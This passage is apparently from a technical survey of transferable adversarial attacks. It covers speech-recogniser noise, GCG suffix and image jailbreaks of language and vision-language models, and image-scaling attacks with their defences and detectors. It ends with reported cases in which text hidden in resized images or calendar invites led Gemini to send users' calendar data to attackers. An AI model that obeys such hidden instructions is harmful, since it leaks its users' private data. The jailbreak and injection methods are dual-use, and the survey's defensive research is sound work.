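They optimised noise for 85 recordings against two such models at once, Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT, and used a third, Data2Vec Base, to choose which version of the noise to keep. The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 30 dB. In the table, the targeted score is one minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, so 80.9% doesn't mean that 80.9% of recordings produced that exact sentence. The untargeted score is the word error rate against the spoken words, capped at 100%.

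| Target model | Data for self-supervised pretraining | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT XLarge | Audiobooks | 80.9% | 100% |
| Data2Vec Large | Audiobooks | 66.0% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 Large | Audiobooks | 50.7% | 100% |
| WavLM Base | Audiobooks and other speech | 21.7% | 100% |
| Wav2Vec 2.0 Large | Common Voice | 19.7% | 100% |
| Speech2Text | None | 7.3% | 63.3% |
| SpeechBrain Transformer | None | 6.5% | 90.6% |

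The two source models had also learned from audiobooks, and targeted attacks transferred less well to models pretrained on different data. Untargeted attacks transferred much more widely. On the last two models, the noise almost never produced the attacker's words but still made most of the transcript wrong. But some recognisers resist untargeted noise built on other models, as Whisper did in Xie and colleagues' attack on live speech.

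To test whether pretraining was the cause, Olivier and colleagues compared versions of Wav2Vec 2.0 with and without it. Attacks built on well-trained pretrained versions got about 25% to 47% of the target text's characters right on other pretrained versions, and at most about 11% on versions trained from scratch. The models' accuracy doesn't explain the gap, because attacks still transferred to one pretrained version that was fine-tuned on only ten hours of speech and made about as many errors as a version trained from scratch.

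The researchers argue that ordinary training lets each recogniser rely on whichever features are enough for transcription, while predicting hidden sound forces models to learn nearly all of them, so two pretrained models would share more features. The experiments establish the effect of pretraining, but the researchers didn't measure the overlap in features. Pretraining alone also wasn't enough, since the attack transferred only when they left on the source model's dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and keeps the noise from fitting that model too closely.

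### Commercial speech services

An attacker can avoid the transfer problem by optimising against the target's outputs. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*, attacked services that return only a final transcript. Their program, Occam, divides the audio samples into groups and improves each group with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries random variations and then searches near the best ones. It succeeded every time on speech services from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, using about 30,000 queries per attack. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 14.37 dB, which means the noise had about 19% of the recording's amplitude and was clearly audible.

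*ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reduced the average to 35 queries by starting from a speech synthesiser. A synthesiser turns written text into vectors that represent its linguistic content, then turns those vectors into sound. ALIF perturbs the vectors until people can't understand the speech but the target service still transcribes the command. Its average success rate was at least 95.8% on four commercial services, and a version for playback through the air reached 81.3%. The paper puts the price of 300,000 queries to Google's service at about $1,200, a rate at which 30,000 queries cost about $120 and 35 cost 14 cents. But listeners hear garbled, stuttering speech, so ALIF doesn't hide a command in a normal recording.

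Cheng and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a recogniser on new data can disable recordings built on the previous version, which they attribute to shifts in the model's decision boundary. To keep working after an update, a recording therefore has to transfer from the old version to the new one. They report that ALIF's recordings were robust to such updates.

Zheng and colleagues also made a version of Occam that needs no queries. They used gradients from their own model to recover the parts of a spoken command that matter most for recognition, then blended those parts into another recording. Played through the air to Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, Amazon Echo and iFlytek's assistant, these recordings worked 52% of the time on average. Volunteers recognised the command in only 6.4% of them after one hearing. This is targeted transfer to commercial systems, but the added sound had about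 a third of the original recording's amplitude (a signal-to-noise ratio of 9.65 dB). It also contained parts of the real command, which any recogniser should respond to.

Attackers who only want errors can instead remove parts of the signal that recognisers need but people don't. *Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (2019) splits a recording into components and discards the weakest, up to a threshold that differs between recognisers. Recordings altered enough to fool Google's telephone model, the hardest to fool, also fooled any other tested model at least 42% of the time. Recordings altered to fool a weaker model were less likely to fool a stronger one, because weaker models fail after smaller changes. According to Abdullah and colleagues, signal-processing attacks can produce clean-sounding speech that recognisers transcribe wrongly, or noise that they transcribe as a chosen phrase, but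 not yet clean-sounding speech that they transcribe as a chosen phrase.

### Suffixes on language models

Zou and colleagues reported that GCG suffixes optimised on open models also jailbroke commercial assistants, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, repeat this claim but refer readers to Meade, Patel and Reddy's *Universal adversarial triggers are not universal*.

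How well a suffix transfers varies with the target. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, optimised suffixes on pairs of vision-language models and tested them on 14 others, without giving any of the models an image. The success rate of a single attack ranged from 0% on some targets to 100% on others. Suffixes tended to transfer better between models built on the same language model, but sharing an image encoder made little difference.

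*Breadth Beats Depth* tries to choose transferable suffixes without querying the target model. It makes ten runs of 30 steps on the source model instead of one run of 500, continues the best four suffixes for 50 steps each, and picks one from the whole pool. It favours suffixes that work on many training requests and have a low loss on the hardest ones. The table gives success rates for suffixes built on Llama 2.

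| Target | GCG | GCG with suffix selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (source) | 43.7% | 78.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.0% | 93.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 72.2% | 86.0% |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 49.8% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 44.8% | 56.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.3% | 80.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 5.8% | 7.2% |

The average over the seven targets rose from 52.5% to 69.7%. It reached only 57.0% with multiple runs when the final suffix was chosen by average loss alone, so a low average loss on the source model evidently does not reliably predict whether a suffix will transfer.

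The ordinary GCG suffixes worked better on several targets than on Llama 2 itself, so a high success rate may partly reflect how readily the target complies. Even the selected suffixes nearly always failed on Gemma. None of the targets is a current flagship model.

Any harmful answer to the request counts as a success against a language model, which is a less specific goal than making a speech recogniser output an exact sentence. This probably makes transfer between models easier, although none of these studies compares the two kinds of goal on a language model.

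### Image jailbreaks on vision-language models

Adversarial images transfer well between classifiers, and adversarial suffixes transfer at least sometimes between language models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether image jailbreaks transfer between vision-language models, using more than 40 open ones. Images optimised to make a model answer harmful requests always worked on that model, usually within 500 gradient steps, but had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. An image optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight, about as quickly as a single model, but none outside the group.

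Attack images transferred only between nearly identical models. In one test, an image raised the score for harmful, helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on models that had the same starting weights as the source but were trained on additional data. The score on the source was about 87.5%. Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. An image built on a model after one pass through the data produced a score of about 40% on the same model after three passes, not far above the 30% that model scored without an attack. When the image was built using eight closely related models, most targets scored close to the maximum.

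The attacks failed completely on one closely related model. Its developers had first trained only the connector, the small network that passes the image encoder's output to the language model, before training the connector and language model together. Schaeffer and colleagues inferred that the connector matters. They also conjectured that an image has so many possible versions that the optimiser can easily find one that works only on the source model. A 512 by 512 colour image has about 10^1,900,000 versions, compared with about 10^100 for a GCG suffix. They didn't test this, and it can't be the whole explanation, because even a tiny CIFAR-10 picture has about 10^7,400 versions and attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers do transfer.

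Gupta and colleagues' reply develops the idea about the connector by distinguishing changes to a model's input from changes to its internal vectors. Suppose a network computes f(x) = w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector and w is a list of weights. Rotating the internal vectors and adjusting the weights to match gives a second network with the same output for every input, so any change to x affects both networks equally. But adding δ to the internal vector changes the first network's output by w · δ and the second's by w · Qδ, where Q is the rotation. If w and δ are both (1, 0) and Q is a quarter turn, the first change is 1 and the second is 0. For a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the second change averages about 1.2% of the size of the first and is as likely to help the model as to harm it.

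Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues tested the idea on several kinds of model. Among ten CIFAR-10 classifiers that differed only in random seed, targeted pixel perturbations worked about as well on new networks as on the source, while perturbations of internal layers mostly failed to transfer. Optimised embeddings placed before a prompt didn't transfer between independently developed language models, but they did transfer between fine-tuned versions of one Llama 3 model, whose internal vectors were nearly parallel.

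On this account, an image acts on a vision-language model much like a change to its internal vectors, because each connector translates images in its own way. Gupta and colleagues found that the vectors leaving the connector differed between every pair of models they compared. When they bypassed the connector and optimised those vectors directly against the language model, the attack transferred. This is the best-tested explanation for image jailbreaks, but it covers only models with a separate connector. It also depends on measured similarity between models, since these models take pixels as input just as a classifier does.

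Other researchers have reported much higher rates on commercial models. *JailBound* (2025) reports success rates of 75.24% on GPT-4o, 70.06% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 56.55% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports between 38% and 53% on Gemini, depending on the set of requests, compared with less than 5% for a basic attack. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that transfer was impossible. But both newer methods also change the wording of the request, so their results don't show how much of their success comes from the image transferring between models.

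## How image-scaling attacks work

An image-scaling attack does not have to transfer between models because it targets the resizing code that runs before the model, which many models share. In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) altered a photograph of a sheep so that it became a photograph of a wolf when software shrank it to a classifier's input size. The classifier correctly labeled the resized image "White Wolf".

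Most image networks in use at the time accepted only one input size. VGG and ResNet, two common classifiers, take pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, and Inception V3 takes 299 by 299. A self-driving network from Nvidia takes 200 by 66, although none of the cameras Nvidia recommended for it produced pictures of that size. Software therefore has to resize most pictures before the network can use them, usually by downscaling, which reduces the number of pixels.

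### Finding the altered image

The attacker starts with a large source image S, which people are meant to see, and a small target image T, which the model is meant to receive. The aim is to find the smallest change Δ that makes the resized picture match the target:

minimise ‖Δ‖₂², subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε

Every pixel of S + Δ must also stay between 0 and 255. Xiao and colleagues set ε to 1% of that range, so each pixel of the resized picture had to be within about 2.5 steps of the target. Like the Carlini-Wagner attack, this method looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen result, but the result is a picture instead of a label, and the formula doesn't include the classifier.

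Downscaling code normally computes each output pixel as a weighted average of some input pixels, and works on the two directions separately. The whole operation is therefore two matrix multiplications:

D = L(S + Δ)R

If S has m rows and n columns and the output D has m′ rows and n′ columns, then L is an m′ by m matrix that shrinks the columns, and R is an n by n′ matrix that shrinks the rows. Their entries depend on the algorithm and the two sizes, but not on the picture. An attacker can measure them instead of working through the source code. To find L, Xiao and colleagues resize a picture that is black except for a white diagonal, and divide the result by 255.

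With L and R fixed, the constraints are linear and the quantity to minimise is a sum of squares. This makes the task a quadratic programme, which standard software can solve optimally. Attacks that follow gradients through a neural network are not guaranteed to find the best solution.

Solving for all the pixels at once would be slow, so Xiao and colleagues split the problem. The resizing code shrinks the picture horizontally and then vertically, and the attack works backwards:

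1. Shrink S horizontally only, which gives an intermediate picture with m rows and n′ columns.
2. For each column of this picture, find the smallest change that makes L turn it into the matching column of T.
3. Use the altered intermediate picture as a new target. For each row of S, find the smallest change that makes R turn it into the matching row of that target.
4. Do the same for each colour channel.

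For a picture of 896 by 896 pixels reduced to 224 by 224, the full problem has 802,816 unknowns per colour. The split version has 224 column problems and 896 row problems, with 896 unknowns each. According to Xiao and colleagues, the computation needed grows at least with the square of the number of unknowns. If it grows at that minimum rate, splitting reduces the work by a factor of about 700. The combined solution may be slightly worse than the best one.

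For example, suppose a column has eight pixels, all with the value 100, and the algorithm keeps only the first and the fifth. If the target values are 220 and 30 and ε = 2, the smallest change adds 118 to the first pixel, subtracts 68 from the fifth, and leaves the other six unchanged.

Xiao and colleagues also describe a weaker form of the attack, in which the attacker chooses only the target. The large picture then has to look as different from the target as possible, but it may be meaningless to a viewer.

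### What the attacker must know

The attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm and the output size, but nothing about the model's parameters or training data. The algorithm and size are often easy to guess because developers tend to reuse well-known networks and the default settings of a few software libraries.

For services that hide these details, Xiao and colleagues tested 100 possible sizes and six algorithms, or 600 combinations. Each test picture contained four small hidden pictures, of a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat, each visible under only one combination. The animal the service reported showed which combination it used. Testing all 600 took up to 150 pictures and a few minutes.

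They then altered 935 photographs that showed no sheep or similar animals, so that each would shrink to a photograph of a sheep. The image services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent labelled every one "sheep" or "goat". Microsoft Azure, which returned several descriptive tags, tagged more than 60% of the pictures "sheep" with confidence above 0.9. These were image-labelling services of 2019. Later attacks on AI assistants hide written instructions instead of animals.

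The output size has to be exactly right. Lohn (2020) demonstrated this in *Downscaling Attack and Defense* with a simpler attack on TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. TensorFlow's default scaling method at the time read four input pixels for each output pixel, so Lohn copied each pixel of the small picture into the four places where it would be read, without having to solve an optimisation problem. He hid 1,000 pictures of 299 by 299 pixels in pictures of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, which changed about 9% of the large pictures' pixels. The table shows how often each classifier's first answer was correct.

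| Classifier and input size | Unaltered pictures | Altered, label of the visible picture | Altered, label of the hidden picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3, 299 × 299 | 86.9% | 0.2% | 86.6% |
| VGG16, 224 × 224 | 71.3% | 34.3% | 0.0% |

Inception recognised the hidden pictures almost as well as ordinary ones. VGG16 never recognised them, because the software read a different set of pixels when scaling to 224 by 224. Those pixels still included enough scattered ones from the hidden pictures to make VGG16 err much more often than usual. An attacker can also target both sizes at once. Lohn made a picture that showed a sloth at full size, a shark at 299 by 299 and a boat at 224 by 224.

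Other processing, such as cropping or blurring a picture before resizing it, can disrupt the attack. Cropping changes which pixels the resizing uses, and blurring mixes the altered pixels with their neighbours. Xiao and colleagues say that an attacker who knows these steps can often allow for them. Some pairs of pictures also make the attack harder to hide. For example, a black picture hidden in a white one leaves visible dark dots, however well the optimisation works.

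### Why a few pixels control the result

In 2020, Quiring, Klein and colleagues, in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to the way scaling algorithms choose and weight pixels. Two numbers determine how exposed an algorithm is. The scaling ratio β is the input size divided by the output size, so reducing 896 pixels to 224 gives β = 4. The kernel is the set of weights that the algorithm applies around each sampling position, and its width σ is the number of pixels it covers. For one row of pixels s, the output pixel at position p is

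d(p) = Σᵤ w( g(p) − u ) · s(u), where g(p) = p · β

Here w is the kernel, u runs over the input pixels and g(p) is the sampling position. The algorithm moves forward by β pixels for each output pixel but covers only σ of them. If β is larger than σ, it skips the pixels in between. In two dimensions, the share of pixels that can affect the output is at most

r = (σₕ · σᵥ) / (βₕ · βᵥ)

where h and v stand for the horizontal and vertical directions. A kernel two pixels wide covers a quarter of the picture at β = 4, but only 4% at β = 10. The attacker can usually lower this share by starting with a larger picture.

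Nearest-neighbour scaling, the simplest method, has a kernel one pixel wide and copies a single input pixel to each output pixel. When it reduces an image from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224, it uses one pixel in every block of 16 and ignores the other 15. To change an output pixel by d, the attacker changes the corresponding input pixel by d, which gives a squared perturbation of d². The average brightness of the block changes by only d/16, so the picture looks much the same from a normal viewing distance.

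If the algorithm instead averages all 16 pixels, changing the average by d through a single pixel would require shifting that pixel by 16d. This is possible only for very small d because pixel values stop at 0 and 255. The smallest squared perturbation is 16d², which comes from changing all 16 pixels by d. The block's average then changes by d, so anyone looking at the large picture sees the target too.

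For any set of weights wᵢ, the smallest squared perturbation that changes one output pixel by d is d² / Σwᵢ², if the kernels don't overlap and no pixel reaches its limit. At β = 4, this gives:

| Method | Pixels read in each block of 16 | Smallest squared perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | d² |
| Bilinear, sampling halfway between pixels | 4 | 4d² |
| Plain average | 16 | 16d² |

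The underlying fault is aliasing, a term from signal processing for the false, coarser patterns that appear when a program samples a signal too sparsely. To represent a repeating pattern, the program needs at least two samples per repeat, so one sample every four pixels can represent only patterns that repeat every eight pixels or more. A black picture with a one-pixel-wide white vertical line every four pixels looks dark grey from a distance, but a program that keeps every fourth column returns pure white or pure black, depending on where it starts. An anti-aliasing filter prevents this by averaging out the fine detail before sampling. Quiring and colleagues describe the scaling attack as targeted aliasing, because the attacker adds fine detail that turns into a chosen picture when sampled.

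They read the source code of three popular libraries to find the kernel widths:

| Algorithm | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not available | 6β |
| Area (plain average) | β | β | β |

In their 2019 and 2020 versions, OpenCV and TensorFlow used fixed kernel widths for most methods, so they skipped more pixels as the scaling ratio grew. Pillow widened its kernels in proportion to the ratio, except for nearest neighbour. Lohn instead says Pillow resists the attacks because it shrinks the picture in several steps. Bilinear scaling was the default in the frameworks built on all three libraries.

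Some scaling ratios make the attack even easier. The bilinear, bicubic and Lanczos kernels are zero at every whole-number distance from their centre, so if each sampling position falls exactly on a pixel, that pixel gets all the weight and the method works like nearest neighbour. This happened in OpenCV when β was an odd whole number and in TensorFlow when it was any whole number. Xiao and colleagues' laboratory tests reduced images from 672 pixels wide to 224, a ratio of exactly 3, so some of their successes against bilinear and bicubic scaling were probably in effect attacks on nearest neighbour.

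Quiring and colleagues avoided this by testing many ratios between 2 and 10. They paired 600 ImageNet photographs with targets from other categories and checked whether VGG19 recognised the hidden picture. It always did with every fixed-width method, and did 87% of the time with Pillow's bilinear scaling. They then asked 36 people what they saw in the large pictures. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, most participants missed the hidden picture at ratios above 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, participants always noticed it, so an attacker could still control Pillow's output but couldn't hide the attack.

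### Three conditions for an attack of this kind

This analysis suggests three conditions that a system must meet for such an attack to work:

- People see one version of the input, and the model receives another.
- The step that turns one version into the other is fixed and predictable.
- A small part of the input controls the result of that step.

The attack depends on all three conditions. If a picture already has the model's input size, it needs no scaling, so people see the same version the model receives and the attacker can't hide the target. If the software removed rows and columns at random before scaling, the attacker wouldn't know which pixels to change. If every pixel counted equally, the attacker would have to alter the whole picture. None of these conditions is specific to images, so sound and text could in principle meet them as well.

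Ordinary adversarial examples don't depend on any of these conditions. They exploit what the model has learned, so they can work even when people and the model receive exactly the same picture. They make the model misidentify that picture, whereas in a scaling attack the model correctly identifies a different picture from the one people see. Adversarial training doesn't help against scaling attacks, because even a model that resisted every small perturbation would still be vulnerable to them.

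The usual L∞ bound for image attacks allows every pixel to change by up to 8 steps. The scaling attack in the earlier column example changed one pixel by 118 steps and left most of the others unchanged. The bound would rule out this attack, although people may not notice the result.

Transfer is also easier to predict for scaling attacks than for ordinary adversarial examples. A scaling attack works on any competent classifier that uses the same scaling algorithm and input size, regardless of its training. Lohn's results for VGG16 show the effect of a different input size.

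### Wider kernels and cleaned pixels

The most direct defence is to use every pixel when scaling. Area scaling does this by replacing each block of pixels with its average. Quiring and colleagues designed two attacks against it. One spreads the change over the whole block, and the other sets as few pixels as possible to black or white to reach the required average. Both attacks always produced the target after scaling, but they overwrote so much of the source that the target became visible in every picture. The second attack typically had to change about half of the pixels, and never fewer than 28%.

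They measured the damage by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the mean squared change with the largest possible pixel value. They treated values above 25 dB as a close match to the original and values below 15 dB as a failed attack. The two attacks averaged 8.6 and 6.7 dB. Values of this order follow from the worked example. If the source and target typically differ by 80 steps, altering one pixel in 16 gives 22 dB and altering all of them gives 10 dB. Even when the attacker could choose the source that most resembled the target, the averages rose only to 16 and 12 dB, and the target was still visible.

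Quiring and colleagues also tried to hide the changes needed to attack Pillow's wider kernels. They let the attacker change two pixels freely in each kernel window and the others by at most 10 steps. Under these limits, the attack never worked with bilinear scaling and worked on 0.83% of pictures with bicubic scaling. The one successful picture had obvious traces of the target.

Averaging has some drawbacks. In Lohn's test, TensorFlow's anti-aliasing option reduced recognition of the hidden pictures to chance, but it also lowered Inception's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 86.9% to 85.0%, which Lohn attributes to blurring. With anti-aliasing, Inception correctly identified 82.1% of the visible pictures in the attack images. Anti-aliasing can also be orders of magnitude slower on large images.

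Developers who have to keep a vulnerable algorithm can repair the pixels it will read. Quiring and colleagues' median filter replaces each of these pixels with the median of a surrounding 2β by 2β window. The median excludes every pixel that the algorithm reads, since the attacker may have altered them. For nearest-neighbour scaling at β = 4, the window has 64 pixels, and the filter takes the median of the 60 that the algorithm ignores. A faster version uses a random pixel from those 60 instead of their median.

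Both filters stopped every existing attack. After the median filter, VGG19 made the same prediction as for the original source image in at least 99.6% of cases. The random filter restored the original prediction in 88.1% to 97.7% of cases, but it also changed the prediction for some unaltered images, up to about one in nine with nearest-neighbour scaling.

To get past the filters, the attacker has to alter the neighbouring pixels as well. The median filter remained effective until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each window, and changing even 20% left clear traces. Participants in a second viewing test recognised the manipulation in most pictures. In the rest, the distortion was often so strong that they had trouble identifying anything.

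Xiao and colleagues had earlier suggested removing random rows or columns to make the scaling step unpredictable. They didn't report testing this. They also considered rejecting pictures of the wrong size, but this is impractical for services that accept public uploads.

### Detecting the hidden picture

A defender can repair an image without learning that somebody tampered with it. This matters for training data, where an attacker can use scaling to hide a backdoor. The attacker adds a small mark that appears only after downscaling, and the model learns to associate the mark with a certain label. The attacker can later trigger that label by showing the model the mark.

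Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, compared two ways to find such changes, one of which looks for regular patterns in the picture's frequencies. An attack on an 896-pixel row reduced to 224 pixels alters the row at 224 evenly spaced places, which produces peaks at multiples of 224 cycles per row. A defender who knows the two sizes can therefore predict where the peaks will be. The "peak distance" method measures how far the strongest peak in each region is from its expected position, and "peak spectrum" measures how strong the frequencies are around those positions.

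The other approach compares pixels. The defender can shrink the picture, enlarge it again and compare the result with the original, or clean the picture with the median filter and see how much it changes. To detect changes in a small area, the defender has to compare the pictures patch by patch.

The table gives the average accuracy on equal numbers of altered and unaltered pictures, so guessing would score 50%. In one test the attacker replaced the whole downscaled picture, and in the other the attacker only added a small black square to it.

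| Method | Whole picture | Small square |
|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Median filter, whole-picture comparison | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Shrink and enlarge | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| Median filter, patch comparison of the pixels read | 96.5% | 76.4% |

An earlier detector, which counted peaks anywhere in the spectrum, scored exactly 50% in both tests. Ordinary photographs can have peaks too, for example from the bars of a car's radiator grille.

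The frequency methods did best on existing attacks, but an adaptive attacker could defeat them. Adding false peaks away from the expected positions reduced the accuracy of peak distance to 61.9%, while the attack on the classifier still worked 99.3% of the time. Weakening the frequencies that reveal the attack to a fifth of their strength reduced the accuracy of peak spectrum to 63.1%, but it also lowered the attack's success rate to 83.7%. When the attacker hid only the small square, the same weakening reduced detection to 48.5% without making the backdoor less effective.

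Quiring and colleagues argue that the pixel comparisons should withstand adaptive attackers. Enlarging a picture uses every pixel, so a hidden picture that appears after shrinking remains after enlarging. They didn't run an adaptive attack on these detectors, and relied partly on the earlier tests of the median filter. They acknowledge that an attacker might spread a backdoor over several patches, and recommend combining both kinds of detection with scaling that prevents the attack.

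### Attacking the scaling step and the model together

These defences assume the attacker wants to hide an entire picture. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022) instead uses the scaling step to hide an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which is much smaller. It assumes the attacker sees only the model's final label but has already worked out the scaling algorithm and any filter in front of it.

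Gao and colleagues built on existing attacks that find a picture near the boundary between two labels. These attacks add random noise to the picture many times and use the resulting labels to estimate a useful direction in which to change it. On a large picture, most random noise falls on pixels that the scaling code ignores. Gao and colleagues instead draw noise at the model's small input size and compute a large noise pattern that shrinks to roughly that shape. They do this using the gradient of the scaling step, which requires no queries to the model.

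The experiment used ImageNet pictures of 672 by 672 pixels and a ResNet-50 that takes 224 by 224. The table shows the results of one such attack, HopSkipJump, after 20,000 queries per picture. Perturbation is measured as the L2 norm divided by the scaling ratio, which allows a fair comparison between small and large pictures.

| Attack | Median perturbation | Success rate with perturbation up to 1.0 |
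|---|---|---|
| Small picture, no scaling step | 0.94 | 53% |
| Large picture, ordinary noise | 0.82 | 60% |
| Large picture, noise fitted to the scaling step | 0.28 | 90% |
| Same attack against the median filter | 0.68 | 67% |

Another test, on a model that judges whether a person's mouth is slightly open, helps explain the gain. The adjusted perturbation was 3.58 with no scaling, 1.17 at a ratio of 3 and 0.70 at a ratio of 5. Multiplying the last two by their ratios gives about 3.5 each time, so the attacker made nearly the same total change in all three cases, but the larger pictures had many more pixels that stayed the same. The L∞ norm shows no comparable benefit because the pixels that the algorithm reads still have to change by as much as before.

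The median filter is weaker here because the attacker needs only a small change. Take a window with the values 90, 100, 110, 118, 120, 121, 125, 140 and 200, whose median is 120. To raise the median to 200, as the hidden picture of a different animal might require, the attacker has to change four pixels by 60 to 80 steps each. Raising it to 125 takes changes of only 5 and 4 steps to two pixels. Quiring and colleagues had tested the filter only against the large changes needed to hide whole pictures.

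An attacker still has to allow for the median filter, whose output often stays the same when a single pixel changes and so gives the search little guidance. Gao and colleagues replaced the median with a weighted average of the middle values when estimating directions, but kept the real median when testing the picture. Without this change, the attack had a median perturbation of 2.31, which was worse than the result of the attack on small pictures.

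Three detectors from earlier work also failed to stop the attack. Shrinking and then enlarging an attacked picture changed it no more than it changed unaltered photographs, and the perturbation left no obvious peaks in the spectrum. Gao and colleagues left open whether a detector trained on such pictures would find the attack. Quiring and colleagues excluded this attack from their detection tests because it depends on the model, so their high accuracy figures don't apply to it.

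The attack also worked on Tencent's commercial image service. In a test on 100 photographs, with 3,000 queries costing $1.18 for each photograph, using the scaling step raised the success rate within a perturbation of 2.0 from 21.8% to 51.7%.

Only the random filter prevented the attacker from gaining an advantage. Its random choices give every pixel in the window the same weight on average, so it behaves like area scaling and leaves no small set of pixels to exploit. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend scaling algorithms that are robust by design instead of filters added to vulnerable ones, although changing the algorithm may require retraining the model. A model with a robust scaling algorithm is still open to ordinary adversarial examples, but the attacker can no longer use scaling to make them harder to see.

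## Image scaling against deployed AI assistants

Xiao and colleagues used image scaling to change the label a classifier gave a picture. AI assistants can also read text in images, so an attacker can hide written instructions instead of a picture of an animal. In August 2025, the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* that this worked on several commercial products. The user uploads an ordinary-looking picture, the software shrinks it, and the hidden text appears in the smaller version that the model receives. If the model follows that text, the result is a prompt injection.

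Trail of Bits demonstrated the attack on:

- Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant
- Vertex AI Studio, Google's developer site, with a Gemini model
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, reached through a separate command-line tool
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI assistant from another company

The model in the Vertex AI demonstration was Gemini 2.5, according to El lado del mal's *Prompt Injection con Advesarial Preprocesing Attacks en Imágenes usando Anamorpher* (2026). Trail of Bits said the problem extended well beyond these products but gave no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

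### Making text appear

Trail of Bits also released Anamorpher, an open-source tool that builds such pictures for nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling. Bicubic scaling computes each output pixel as a weighted sum of a 4 by 4 block of input pixels, and Anamorpher's bicubic method relies on those weights being unequal. In OpenCV's version, when the sampling point falls midway between pixels, the four central pixels each have a weight of about 0.35, while the other twelve have weights close to zero.

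Suppose the software shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width and height, so that each four-by-four block of pixels becomes one output pixel. Brightening the four central pixels of a block by 43 steps raises the output pixel by about 60 steps but raises the block's average brightness by only 11. A person looking at the large picture sees something close to the average.

Anamorpher starts with a picture that has large dark areas. It uses least-squares optimisation to find changes that turn the background of a dark area red after downscaling, while leaving the pixels that form the letters mostly unchanged. The downscaled picture then shows black text on red, with much more contrast than the full-size one.

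### Test patterns

Xiao and colleagues used pictures with hidden animals to find out how a service resized uploads. Trail of Bits instead used checkerboards, concentric circles, stripes and slanted edges, because each resizing algorithm distorts these patterns differently.

When a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide is reduced to a quarter of its width and height, the result depends on the scaling algorithm. Nearest-neighbour scaling keeps every fourth pixel in each direction, and these all have the same colour, so the result is solid black or solid white. Averaging gives an even grey. Bicubic scaling has some negative weights, which leave faint halos beside sharp edges. Blurring, colour errors and the treatment of the picture's borders give further clues. Trail of Bits reports that the patterns were usually enough to identify both the algorithm and the library's implementation of it.

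### Automatic approval in the Gemini command line

In the Gemini CLI demonstration, a hidden instruction made the assistant send data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address. The assistant could do this because Trail of Bits had connected it to Zapier, a service that links apps. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give a language model access to outside tools.

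Gemini CLI normally asks the user before it runs such a tool. Trail of Bits used Zapier's default configuration, which turned on a setting called "trust" that approved every tool call automatically. Without that setting, the hidden text would still have reached the model, but the user could have refused the request.

Google's documentation for Gemini CLI now lists the "trust" setting as off by default and warns users to turn it on only for servers they completely control, which excludes Zapier's. This is general advice about tools and does not change how images are resized. SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes no comment from Google or Genspark, and neither that article nor Trail of Bits' post mentions a fix.

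### Why software still shrinks uploads

Many newer models accept pictures of various sizes, unlike the classifiers of 2019, but the app around the model may still shrink a large photograph to save bandwidth or computing time, or because another component has a size limit. Trail of Bits makes this point, and expects the attack to matter even more on phones and other small devices, where fixed input sizes are more common and the built-in scaling code is often poor.

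A newer model therefore doesn't necessarily remove the weakness, and a developer can introduce it by resizing images before passing them to a model that doesn't need them resized.

### Concealment and obedience

Resizing hides the instruction from the user, but the attack also depends on the model treating text in the picture as a command. Attackers can exploit that tendency without resizing an image. For example, The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes an attack by Miggo Security that used plain text in the description of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Gemini an ordinary question about their schedule, Gemini also wrote a summary of their private meetings into a new calendar event, which in many companies the attacker could read. Google has since fixed that flaw.

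In July 2026, Sood reported in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* that instructions hidden in a harmless-looking picture could lead AI coding assistants to expose sensitive data.

Fixing the resizing would make the instruction visible in the uploaded picture, but the model might still follow it. A model that never followed text in pictures would be safe from the injection even without that fix, but an attacker could still use the hidden picture to mislead it about what the image shows.

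### Chameleon

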